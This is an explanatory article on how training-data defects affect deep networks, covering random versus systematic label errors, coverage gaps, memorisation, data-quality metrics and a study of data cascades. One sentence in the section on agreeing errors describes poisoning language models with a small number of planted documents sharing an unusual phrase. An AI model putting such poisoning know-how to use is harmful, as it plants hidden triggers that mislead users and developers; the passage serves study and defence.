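# Why "garbage in, garbage out" matters for deep networks: data quality, its missing metrics, and unseen corner cases

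## What "garbage in, garbage out" claims about a trained network

"Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) is a saying from computing that means a computer given faulty input will produce faulty output, however well the machine itself runs. Engineers now apply it to deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most image recognition, speech recognition and chatbots. Developers train such a network on a large set of examples, called training data, rather than writing out the rules it follows. An automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the answers attached to those examples. In a guide for people who build such models, Google says without qualification that erroneous or badly collected data will produce a low-quality model.

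Whether "garbage in, garbage out" is true of a trained network, and for which kinds of bad data, matters most when the network controls something dangerous. If a car's camera system misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake. An engineer looking for the cause may find that the code is correct and the fault is in the training examples.

### What the saying first meant

The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, recalled in 1864 that two members of Parliament had each asked him whether his machine would still give right answers if someone entered wrong figures. He wrote that he could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question". He did say that an engine could be designed so that if someone stopped it partway and turned its number wheels to the wrong digits, it would still make the next calculation correctly. But this protection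 applied only after the operator had entered the question.

The phrase reached print about a century later. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* points to an appearance in a Hammond, Indiana, newspaper of 10 November 1957, earlier than the 1963 report on a US tax-service computer that was long thought to be the first. The transcript in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) shows that William Mellin, the army programmer interviewed for the article, was talking about sloppy programming, not bad data: "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." The now-familiar sense was clear by October 1961, when a Virginia newspaper wrote that a naval computer's reliability depended on the information fed into it. Two months later, a *Los Angeles Times* reader complained that data-processing people had coined the term to defend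 their position, and that a proper system should include controls on its input.

So the saying has covered both faulty data and faulty programs almost from the start. If a payroll clerk types the wrong hours for one employee, only that payslip is wrong. But if the programmer got the overtime rule wrong, every payslip that includes overtime will be wrong until somebody corrects the rule.

Training data serve the same purpose as the programmer's rule, although they look more like the clerk's hours. Mellin's forgotten version of the proverb therefore fits a neural network better than the version that replaced it. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, explain that no engineer can specify a pedestrian in all its varieties well enough for a rule-based program to recognise one every time. Developers supply examples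 instead. A defect in those examples can then affect every later output of the same sort, even when the camera works and the new image is flawless.

A data defect is harder to trace than an ordinary programming mistake such as a wrong overtime rule, which sits on a line that somebody can find. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, most of them in the car industry. One described a "pixel to torque" problem: when a vehicle acts wrongly, it is hard to know whether the camera image, the training data or the inside of the model caused it. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes such a case in PilotNet, a network built by the chip company NVIDIA to predict the path a car should take. The predicted path sometimes jiggled from one video frame to the next. Engineers eventually traced the jitter to wrong labels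 in the training data, and the path became steadier once they removed those examples. This before-and-after comparison covers only one system, but it shows a data defect showing up as a driving fault.

### How examples set a network's behaviour

One example is a simplified camera system that detects pedestrians. It cuts each camera frame into patches and estimates the probability that each patch shows a pedestrian. (Real detectors also draw a box around each person.) The developers gather $n$ patches, and a human annotator gives each patch $x_i$ a label $y_i$, either "pedestrian" or "background". The network is a function $f$ that turns a patch into a probability, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

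Training needs a score for how wrong the network is on one example. That score is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. If the label is "pedestrian" and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training procedure changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the average loss over all the examples:

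$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This approach is called supervised training. Most of what can go wrong follows from the formula, which compares the network's output with the label, not with what was actually on the street. Suppose an annotator has marked a patch that shows a pedestrian as "background". If the network correctly gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "background" only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the parameters towards missing such people.

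The formula also gives each example equal weight. If 10 patches out of 100,000 show a wheelchair user, and the network gets all 10 wrong at a loss of 2.30 each, those failures add 0.00023 to the average. A situation with no examples adds nothing. Willers and colleagues similarly object that in the usual performance scores, a missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts the same as one directly in front of the car.

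A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low average loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new inputs. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples and test the finished network on those. They want to know the expected loss over all the inputs the network will ever receive. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that nobody can calculate this loss because the full distribution of inputs and answers is unknown, but that the held-out examples give an estimate of it.

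The estimate assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the scenes the car later drives through are all independent draws from the same distribution. For the pedestrian detector, this means that each kind of scene turns up about as often on the road as in the dataset, and that the same sort of patch calls for the same answer. If that fails, and no other assumption takes its place, a good test score implies nothing about performance on the road. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn all the roadside with one simple texture, and the network had learned to find the texture. The story is an anecdote, but the mechanism is ordinary. The test images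 had the same simple texture as the training images, so testing on them could not reveal that the network relied on it.

Even a good match does not last. New vehicle models appear and streets change, while the parameters stay where training left them.

### Three kinds of defect

A random error is a wrong label that occurs by chance, regardless of the input. For example, an annotator working through thousands of patches might accidentally click "background" on a pedestrian.

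Now suppose that the annotators' instructions do not mention people half hidden behind parked cars, and the whole team marks such patches "background". This error is systematic. Similar scenes get the same wrong label, so the network can learn it as a pattern. A subtler case comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a manual for safety engineers. Suppose a detector must locate every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. A person covers many pixels, so annotators need a rule for which point counts as the person's position. The manual's example rule is to use the part of the body closest to the roadway. Annotators who mark the middle of the body instead will record every pedestrian as slightly further from traffic than they are.

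A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in use but is missing from the data, with no wrong label involved. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, takes an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles: detection algorithms ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. Gaps can also be partial. In the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at the car supplier Bosch, mentions pedestrians in shorts. If the dataset has few of them, the detector is more likely to fail on them. The missing examples may also be of things other than people. Gauerhof imagines a detector that often mistakes trees for pedestrians. The team adds more pictures of trees, retrains, finds another false pattern, and starts again.

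Errors can also be partly random and partly systematic. If tired annotators make more mistakes on dark images, those mistakes follow a pattern even though nobody wrote a wrong labeling rule.

Distinguishing the defects still matters because a check that catches one can miss another. A second annotator looking at the same patch will usually catch a random slip, but if both annotators follow the same faulty instructions, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Automated checking has a similar limit. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that his or her team trains a first model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually high loss as a sign of a bad annotation. This finds mistakes on a larger scale than human review could. But the model learned from annotations of the same kind, so a consistent mistake may produce a low loss and go undetected. Neither check can find a coverage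 gap, because the missing cases have no patches to check.

### Good data for one car, bad data for another

Gopinath and colleagues start from the definition of data quality that the information-systems researchers Wang and Strong gave in 1996, "fitness for use". Under this definition, the same data can be good for one task and bad for another. A year of daytime street footage in which every frame is sharp and every label is correct may be an excellent dataset for a delivery robot that works only in daylight, but it is unfit for a car that drives at night.

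The shared-distribution assumption makes this old idea more precise for a trained network. A dataset is fit for a use to the extent that it resembles, in the respects that matter to the task, the data the network will receive in that use. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) similarly suggests that the central problem may be the relationship between the training data and the data the model later analyses. Nobody can therefore judge a dataset's quality without knowing where the network will be used.

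Safety engineers try to write that knowledge down before anyone collects data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* calls for requirements on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a car that must drive at all hours, a completeness requirement might specify samples in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lamps. A relevance requirement might rule out aerial pictures, since the car's cameras would never take them. Accurate data can still be unbalanced. The manual cites a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from male patients.

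*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, uses the same four headings. One of its requirements is that no image may contain more than one pedestrian. That suits the narrow conditions for which the developers designed SMIRK, but the same images would be poor training data for a car driving past a school as children leave in groups.

### The argument, and what would count against it

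Applied to networks that perceive the road, "garbage in, garbage out" has grown into an argument with three premises:

1. A network's reliability depends on the quality of its training data.
2. There is no accepted way to measure that quality.
3. Rare, dangerous events are missing from the training data, and conventional perception systems fail when such events occur.

If all three premises hold, the developers of a pedestrian detector cannot tell from their data how it will behave in the situations where a mistake is most dangerous. The premises also depend on each other. If bad data did no harm, nobody would need to measure data quality. With a good enough measure, engineers could see which events were missing and collect them.

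Plenty of evidence from practice supports the first premise, including the 2021 interview study by Sambasivan and colleagues that coined the term "data cascades". A network that stays reliable on bad data would count against it, and something close to that exists. *From Garbage to Gold* (Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak, 2026) discusses a hospital model in Abu Dhabi that predicted first strokes and heart attacks from several thousand error-prone variables. Nobody cleaned the records by hand. The system grew to cover 588,105 patients and did significantly better than the hospital could have expected from its traditional risk model. The paper attributes this to the fact that many imperfect measurements of the same underlying condition can together identify it, provided that their errors are independent.

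This is a bigger problem for the proverb as Google states it than for the premise. The comparison was with an older risk model, not with the same method on cleaned records, so it doesn't show what cleaning would have added. Lee-St. John and colleagues also derive limits for systematic errors and still see a role for cleaning the outcomes that a model learns to predict, which correspond to the pedestrian labels. They study tables of records, where thousands of variables can compensate for one another's errors. The premise probably has to be narrowed to the claim that some defects damage reliability far more than others.

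A score computed from a dataset and its intended use would refute the second premise if separate teams accepted it and it predicted failures on the road. Measuring one aspect of quality, such as the number of night-time images, would not be enough. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) describes numerous competing frameworks for classifying the aspects of quality, which suggests that the field has little agreement. According to *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, the quality of many datasets is quantified little or not at all. However, this is only evidence of what teams usually do. Good measures could exist that most teams neglect, and that problem would need a quite different remedy than if nobody knew how to build such a measure.

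The third premise makes two claims, either of which could fail alone. The first is that the events are missing. A product owner who analyses vehicle fleet data told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware, which might explain why. A team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst tenth, which by this person's figures accounts for 95% of the fatal accidents. These figures come from one practitioner, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Collecting more data with the same hardware would not help. The same product owner used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases that are hard to observe. If such scenarios were faithful enough to stand in for the missing events, the first claim would fail.

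The other claim is that networks fail in situations missing from their training data. A perception system that handled unfamiliar situations safely, or recognised them as unfamiliar in time for the car to slow down, would be evidence against this claim, even if the training data covered no more situations than they do now.

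## Which errors in training data a network averages out and which it learns

Whether a network averages out wrong labels or learns them depends largely on whether those labels agree with one another. A network can learn the right answers even when half the labels are wrong, if the errors mostly disagree, but it can learn a wrong answer from errors that agree even when they make up fewer than one label in a hundred.

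### When the true class keeps its lead

Suppose a camera system sorts image patches into $k$ classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car and dog. Annotators choose a wrong label with probability $e$, and when they do, every wrong class is equally likely. The true class then gets a share $1-e$ of the labels, and each of the $k-1$ wrong classes gets $e/(k-1)$. The true class remains the most common label as long as

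$$1-e>\frac{e}{k-1},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad e<\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the true class gets 0.50 of the labels and each wrong class gets about 0.056. The true class remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. For a detector with two classes, "pedestrian" and "background", that threshold is 50%, because every wrong label goes to the same class.

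For patches the network cannot tell apart, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the labels. An ideal network trained on the noisy ten-class data would therefore give a pedestrian patch a probability of about 0.50 for "pedestrian" and 0.056 for each other class. Its top answer would be right, although it would be less confident than it should be.

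In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. About ten of those 100 random labels are correct by chance, so 11 labels in 101 are correct, while each wrong digit gets about 10. The error rate is 89.1%, just under the 90% threshold. A convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network was 85% accurate with ten random labels for every clean one.

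A network needs more data when its training labels contain random errors. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The whole dataset had to grow from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of clean labels fixed while they added wrong ones. An annotator's mistake normally replaces a correct label, which they found to be more harmful than an extra wrong one.

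Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, arrive at the same threshold from information theory. Their formula gives the fraction of the information about the true class that random errors destroy:

$$\frac{-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)-e\log_2 e+e\log_2(k-1)}{\log_2 k}$$

The result reaches 1 exactly when $e=(k-1)/k$, where a label gives no information about the true class. For ten classes and an error rate of 0.5, it is about 0.78. Each label then carries 22% of the information in a clean one, even though the true class is nine times as likely to be the label as any other class. The threshold therefore describes what a network could learn from unlimited data, and training on a small dataset can fail at error rates well below it.

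### Why scattered errors cancel

The direction of each training step comes from gradients. The gradient for one example measures how the loss on that example would change if each parameter moved slightly, and training usually averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each step.

An untrained ten-class network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, which in this example all start at 0.1. With the loss used here, each training example pushes a class's score by the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest) minus the network's current probability for that class. A correctly labelled pedestrian pushes the "pedestrian" score up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1.

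If half the labels are wrong at random, the average push is $0.50-0.10=0.40$ on "pedestrian" and $0.056-0.10=-0.044$ on every other class. Both are 44% of their size with clean labels, so the errors shorten the step without changing its direction. The average push reaches zero at an error rate of 90%, the same threshold as before.

This is an average over very many examples, and a real batch may contain an unlucky mix. Rolnick and colleagues found that a small network trained to read digits tolerated more noise as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256. They then imitated an infinitely large batch by building the noise into the loss, and accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

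Peng and Jin measured the cancellation directly in GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). They compared the directions of gradients on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Pairs of gradients averaged 0.52 for clean text and 0.001 for corrupted text. When they doubled the batch from four examples to eight, with half the data corrupted, the combined gradient from the clean examples grew from 4.19 to 7.88, while the one from the corrupted examples grew only from 1.42 to 2.06. They took these measurements in one layer of an untrained network, so they are weak evidence about the later stages of training.

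Larger batches were also necessary in practice. When half the tokens were wrong, GPT-2 did not train stably at its normal batch size, and Peng and Jin had to make the batches twelve times larger. A team that used standard settings on very noisy data might see training fail and blame the data, when a larger batch size would have fixed the problem.

### Networks can also memorise wrong labels

Errors cancel out only if the network treats similar images alike, and a large network does not have to. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all of the random labels, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100% on its training images, but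 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

A developer can't tell from a perfect training score whether the labels made sense. When Zhang and colleagues randomly corrupted some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

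The two experiments set up the noise differently, which may explain why that steady rise seems to conflict with the digits result. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, so more noise meant fewer correct labels. Each mislabelled image also kept the same wrong label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In most of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the same image appeared with many different labels. When they instead used a new image for each random label, on a subset of the digits, they found essentially no difference. Still, an annotator's mistake in a stored dataset looks more like the noise in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and results from noise that changes on every pass may underestimate the harm it does.

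In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from a different random starting point. The networks memorised the labels and so ended up agreeing on the training images. On unseen images, they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each became more confident. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on unseen images.

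Memorising a random error makes a network's behaviour arbitrary, and a second network will probably make a different mistake. Engineers could therefore train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This would work less well for a systematic error, because every network trained on it would tend to learn the same wrong answer.

Networks also take longer to learn random labels than true ones. The curves Attri and Guth fitted to their training runs imply that, on very large datasets, a network needs about 10 passes through the data to fit 95% of true labels and about 35 to fit 95% of random ones. This may explain why engineers can find annotation slips by looking for examples with unusually high loss. The network learns the shared pattern first, so the loss on the slips stays high until it memorises them. However, the labels in each of the experiment's datasets were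 either all true or all random, while real datasets contain a mixture.

Wrong labels may also damage only part of a network. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained with data augmentation (altered copies of each image) fitted completely random labels only in their last layers, while the earlier layers learned features that were useful for other tasks. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) investigates whether some inner layers can recognise the true classes much better than the network's final answers suggest. If this is widely true, a team with a badly labelled dataset could keep most of a trained network and retrain only its last layers on a small clean set.

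### The same error rate in different models

Most of these results come from image classifiers. Peng and Jin applied the same rates of random error to language models, classifiers and image generators. They added up to one incorrect example for every correct one and lengthened the training proportionally, so that each model saw as much correct data as it would have without the errors. This separates the harm of adding wrong labels from the harm of losing correct ones.

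| Model and data | Measure | No added errors | Half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | Test loss (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Classifier, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Classifier, ImageNet-1000 | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Image generator, CIFAR-10 | Images that match the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |
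| Image generator, CIFAR-100 | Images that match the requested class | 65.2% | 17.0% |

Peng and Jin describe the language model as remarkably resilient. But the loss is logarithmic, so a seemingly small increase can mean a large drop in probability. When the loss rises from 2.87 to 3.59, the typical probability of the correct next token falls by half, from 5.7% to 2.8%.

A model that had learned the language well, and had also learned that half of all tokens are random, would assign half its probability to random tokens. This would add $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the loss, close to the measured increase of 0.72. The model's ranking of plausible words has probably worsened very little, but its probabilities are badly wrong for clean text.

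The image generator is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture of the class a user asks for. Its pictures scored about as well as before on a standard measure of image quality, but when Peng and Jin checked each one with a separate classifier, fewer than half showed the requested class.

Peng and Jin explain the contrast by how much information each model is given. A classifier produces one label from a whole image, while the generator has to produce a whole image from one label. Another, simpler explanation is that a generator reproduces the errors in its training data, while a classifier gives only its most likely answer. If half the images labelled "cat" show something else, a faithful generator will draw something else about half the time, but the classifier's answer will still be correct. By the same reasoning, the noisy GPT-2 would produce many random words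 if it generated text by sampling from its probabilities. Peng and Jin scored GPT-2 on its loss and the generator on its samples, so part of the gap between them comes from the choice of measure.

Whether a system averages out random errors therefore depends partly on how engineers use its output. A car that reacts to the most likely class might behave well after training on noisy data, but one that brakes only when the probability of "pedestrian" exceeds 0.8 might not brake at all if its network has learned to output 0.5.

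The ImageNet results look like evidence that scale alone protects a classifier from wrong labels. Accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet-1000, which has 1.28 million images, but fell by almost 19 points on ImageNet-100, a subset with a tenth of the classes. Peng and Jin attribute the slight gain to the extra training. In a separate test with a fixed amount of training, where wrong labels displaced correct ones, accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1%, even though half the labels were wrong.

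The comparison with ImageNet-100 is less reliable. At the highest noise level, Peng and Jin list 600 epochs of training for the full dataset and 150 for the subset, with batches four times larger. If an epoch means one pass through the data, as it usually does, the network trained on the subset saw each correct label a quarter as often as intended, and some of the 19 points may come from too little training. Peng and Jin also acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of dataset size. The digits experiment by Rolnick and colleagues varied the number of clean labels directly, so it is better evidence that more clean data helps a network tolerate random errors.

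### Errors that agree with one another

Suppose the training images for the ten-class camera system include people pushing bicycles. They are pedestrians, but the annotators' instructions don't cover them, and annotators label 60% of them "cyclist". If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, "pedestrian" would still be the most common label, at 40% against about 6.7% for each wrong class. Because the errors all go to "cyclist", the loss is lowest when the network assigns "cyclist" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" only 0.4.

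More data from the same annotators makes this worse. The chance that "cyclist" fails to win a majority through luck is about 3% with 100 such patches and practically zero with 10,000. The extra data only raises the network's confidence in "cyclist", and if the same people label the test images, that answer will count as correct in the test.

The threshold for scattered errors follows from a general rule that the true class must be more common than any single wrong class. If all the errors go to one class, they outnumber the correct labels once the error rate passes 50%, however many classes there are.

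Peng and Jin tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing every corrupted label to the next class in the list, so all mislabeled images of a given class had the same wrong label.

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy with random errors | Accuracy with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

They present the last row as a catastrophic effect of systematic error, because gradients that point the same way cannot cancel. But in the earlier rows, with up to a third of the labels wrong, systematic errors did about the same harm as random ones. The collapse came at 50%, where the true class and the wrong class are equally common and even a perfect learner could only guess between them. Rolnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in the digits when they skewed the random labels towards particular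 wrong classes. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the true one.

A network can learn a systematic error that affects only a small part of a dataset if the error is in the majority among similar inputs. If 500 of 100,000 patches show people pushing bicycles, and 300 of those are labelled "cyclist", only 0.3% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, but most of the labels for people pushing bicycles are. To learn this error, the network must be able to tell these people from other pedestrians. If it can't, the 300 wrong labels are outnumbered by the correct labels of thousands of ordinary pedestrians. A more capable network may therefore learn an annotation error that a cruder one would not.

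This last step is an inference from how the loss works, and the large experiments have not tested it. Rolnick and colleagues introduced errors that depended on an image's class but not on its other content, and Peng and Jin leave errors that depend on the input for future work.

The closest evidence from driving is *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, which traced a jittering path to bad labels. The engineers concluded that even a small number of corrupt examples had a disproportionate effect, and that a few mislabelled "critical segments" of road could cause unexpected failures. PilotNet trained on millions of frames, so mislabelling those segments would barely have changed the error rate for the whole dataset. The engineers don't report how many labels were wrong or compare critical segments with ordinary ones, so their experience is consistent with the local-majority explanation but doesn't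 prove it.

Their remedy, which they called "bad appling", used a trained network to flag suspect labels, like the high-loss check from the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues. The most experienced labellers then corrected those labels. This works when correct labels outnumber bad ones in similar scenes. If most are bad, the network learns the errors and flags the correct labels.

The faults were easy to overlook because the test car smoothed out the jitter and still drove reasonably well. The engineers also noticed that performance sometimes stopped improving as they added training data, often because some of it was corrupt. Performance rose again once they removed the corrupt data.

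PilotNet also learned a systematic flaw in its images. To teach it to recover when a car drifts, the engineers shifted and rotated recorded images so that they appeared to come from a car away from the centre of the lane. The method treated the world as flat, which distorted anything that stood up from the road, such as a utility pole. The distortion revealed how far the image had been shifted. Some networks learned to steer by it and drove worse on real roads, where there was no such distortion. On a scale where 100% meant that a network copied the human driver's position in the lane, affected networks often scored above 50%. When the engineers changed the target from the path a human had driven to the lane centre marked by labellers, the score fell below 5%.

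The overall error rate is also a poor guide to the effect of deliberate tampering. Experiments published in 2025 found that a small, nearly constant number of planted documents can affect language models of very different sizes. If the planted documents share an unusual phrase, a larger body of clean text may still contain no examples of that phrase to counteract their effect.

### Many poor measurements against a few good ones

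The errors discussed so far have mostly been in the labels, but "garbage in, garbage out" also covers faulty inputs, where the case against the saying is stronger. The hospital model from Abu Dhabi did well on thousands of uncleaned variables, which led Lee-St. John and colleagues to work out a theory of when such data should be good enough.

In one account, a small number of hidden conditions, such as a disease process, drive both the outcome and many measurable variables. A variable can mislead because somebody recorded it wrongly (predictor error) or because it is a poor guide to the hidden condition even when recorded perfectly (structural uncertainty). Cleaning the data removes only predictor error.

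Suppose one perfectly recorded test indicates the right condition 80% of the time. Further cleaning can't raise that figure. Now suppose a hospital has 101 sloppy records, each of which indicates the right condition only 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time.

Lee-St. John and colleagues prove a general version of this. With $m$ variables, the probability $P_e$ of identifying the hidden condition wrongly satisfies

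$$P_e(m)\le e^{-mR},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $R$ depends on how well the variables separate the two conditions that are hardest to tell apart. The error shrinks exponentially as variables are added, provided that $R$ stays above zero. A few clean variables may never catch up. The theory doesn't recommend errors, since many clean variables would be better still. It applies when a team can't afford to clean everything and has to choose between a few good variables and many poor ones.

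The proof assumes that the hidden conditions are few compared with the variables, and that different hidden conditions produce distinguishable patterns in the data. It also assumes that, once the hidden conditions are fixed, the variables are independent of each other, and so are their recording errors. Finally, the model must be flexible enough to combine variables in ways that a weighted sum can't.

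Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If a faulty instrument affects all 101 records of a patient in the same direction, the vote reproduces the instrument's error. Lee-St. John and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that some uncertainty can remain even with unlimited variables if the model can't identify which kind of recording error affected a given patient. They hypothesise that a flexible model might learn to recognise a shared error as another hidden condition and discount it, but leave open when this would work.

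Errors in the outcome are more serious than errors in the inputs. If a hospital's coding habits affect both the patient histories and the recorded diagnoses, the model will find a strong relationship between them that does not exist in the patients, and extra variables will not expose it. Lee-St. John and colleagues write that the robustness of their approach "fails spectacularly" in this situation. They are less worried about random errors in the outcome, which a flexible model with many variables may be able to fit without harm. They recommend "Dirty Inputs, Clean Targets", which means spending the cleaning budget on the column the model is supposed to predict.

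The theory is about tables of records, and its main proofs use variables with only two values. It transfers poorly to camera images. A patch contains thousands of pixels, but fog or a dirty lens spoils many of them together, so their errors aren't independent. Redundant inputs can compensate for a bad one, but each patch usually has only one label, so only similar-looking patches with better labels can compensate for a bad label.

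### Changing the data and nothing else

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a public benchmark for language models, directly tests whether data quality matters by keeping the model and training procedure fixed and changing only the data. Participants propose a training set, train a model on it with standard code and settings, and test the result on 53 tasks. Any consistent difference between two entries of the same size then comes from the data.

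In the benchmark's experiments, a key part of building a good training set was model-based filtering, in which a trained model scores documents and the developers keep those that score well. The final model had 7 billion parameters and an ordinary design, which supports the view that the choice of data made an important difference. However, data quality in these experiments is defined by the benchmark scores of the models trained on the data, so a developer can tell which of two training sets is better only after training a model on each.

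Similar experiments can also give evidence against cleaning data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained a series of language models with increasing amounts of toxic text, which developers commonly filter out. With more toxic text, the models became better at recognising toxic content, and their internal representation of toxicity became easier to separate from other things. They also produced more toxic text at first, but standard methods for reducing toxicity after the initial training worked better on models that had seen some of it. Too much toxic text could reverse the benefit, and the best amount is still unknown.

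This is a valid objection to a rule that developers should remove anything unpleasant, but it applies less to errors, because a toxic comment is usually an accurate sample of what people write, while the label "background" on a pedestrian is false. Removing toxic comments leaves the model with fewer examples of something it will encounter in use, just as deleting every frame with rain on the lens would for a model trained on driving data.

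## How data problems spread through a project: the data cascades study

When researchers corrupt labels on purpose, they know which labels are wrong and can measure the effect in a single experiment. On a working project, nobody knows which labels are wrong, and the work is split between people. For example, one person photographs a patient's eye, another labels the photograph, a third trains the network and a fourth uses it in a clinic, and they may work for four different organisations. If the photographer makes a mistake, the person using the network may be the first to notice, perhaps years later.

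Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for uses where an error can seriously harm someone. The researchers, all at Google, held the interviews by video call between May and July 2020. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and were semi-structured, so interviewers had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever came up. Twenty-three participants were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States, and 14 were in East and West African countries, mostly Nigeria. Just over half worked at startups. The largest group, 19 people, worked on health, followed by ten in food and agriculture. Others worked on credit, climate, wildlife conservation and fish farming. Only four worked on public safety, which included traffic violations and self-driving cars, so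 most of the evidence comes from fields other than driving.

The researchers define a data cascade as a series of "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which gradually creates technical debt, a software term for shortcuts and flaws that make later work harder. By this definition, a wrong label leads to a cascade if the team trains a model on it, builds a product around the model and then has to redo the work, but not if somebody corrects the label the same afternoon.

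Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

### Four ways a cascade starts

Sambasivan and colleagues grouped the cascades by cause. The numbers of people below correspond to the percentages they published. The groups overlap because one person could report several kinds of cascade.

| What set off the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
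|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 29 (54.7%) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 23 (43.4%) | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 (32.1%) | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 11 (20.8%) | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In the most common kind of cascade, developers trained a model on clean data and then connected it to cameras or sensors in messy real-world conditions. Three-quarters of the practitioners used hardware to capture data. A road-safety team in India found that its system could miss traffic violations if the weather moved a camera even slightly. A landslide detector in the United States compared pictures from before and after an event, and wrongly flagged clouds, new houses and fresh vegetation as landslides.

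This category mixes faults in the training data with faults in the input a model receives after deployment. The road-safety team's training images may have been fine, but the camera moved afterwards, so the failure looks more like bad input than bad training data. It was also a coverage gap, since training on images from slightly displaced cameras might have prevented it, but a firmer bracket might have prevented it too. The 54.7% therefore isn't the share of practitioners whose training data alone were to blame.

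Other cascades began when developers had to decide what counted as the right answer, which measurements mattered and which records to throw away in a field they did not know well. A practitioner in India who worked on credit assessment said that 10–15% of an insurer's past decisions on claims were wrong. Two assessors could disagree about the same claim, and nobody could correct the old decisions. A model trained on them may average out the insurer's scattered mistakes, but it will probably copy a habit of rejecting one kind of valid claim. An engineer who knows little about insurance cannot tell which kind of mistake the records contain. The interviewed teams mostly brought in experts to collect data or to troubleshoot, not to help make such choices about the data.

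Conflicting rewards cause data problems because the people who collect the data usually have another job. For one wildlife project, field workers often forgot to reset an app that recorded their position, so it logged a point every hour instead of every five minutes. The researcher who needed the data called it useless. In a health project in India, 25–30% of doctors' recordings were shorter than ten minutes, too short for the analysis. The doctors had not wanted to run the test for that long, and the team had to explain why the length mattered. In other projects, some field workers made up data.

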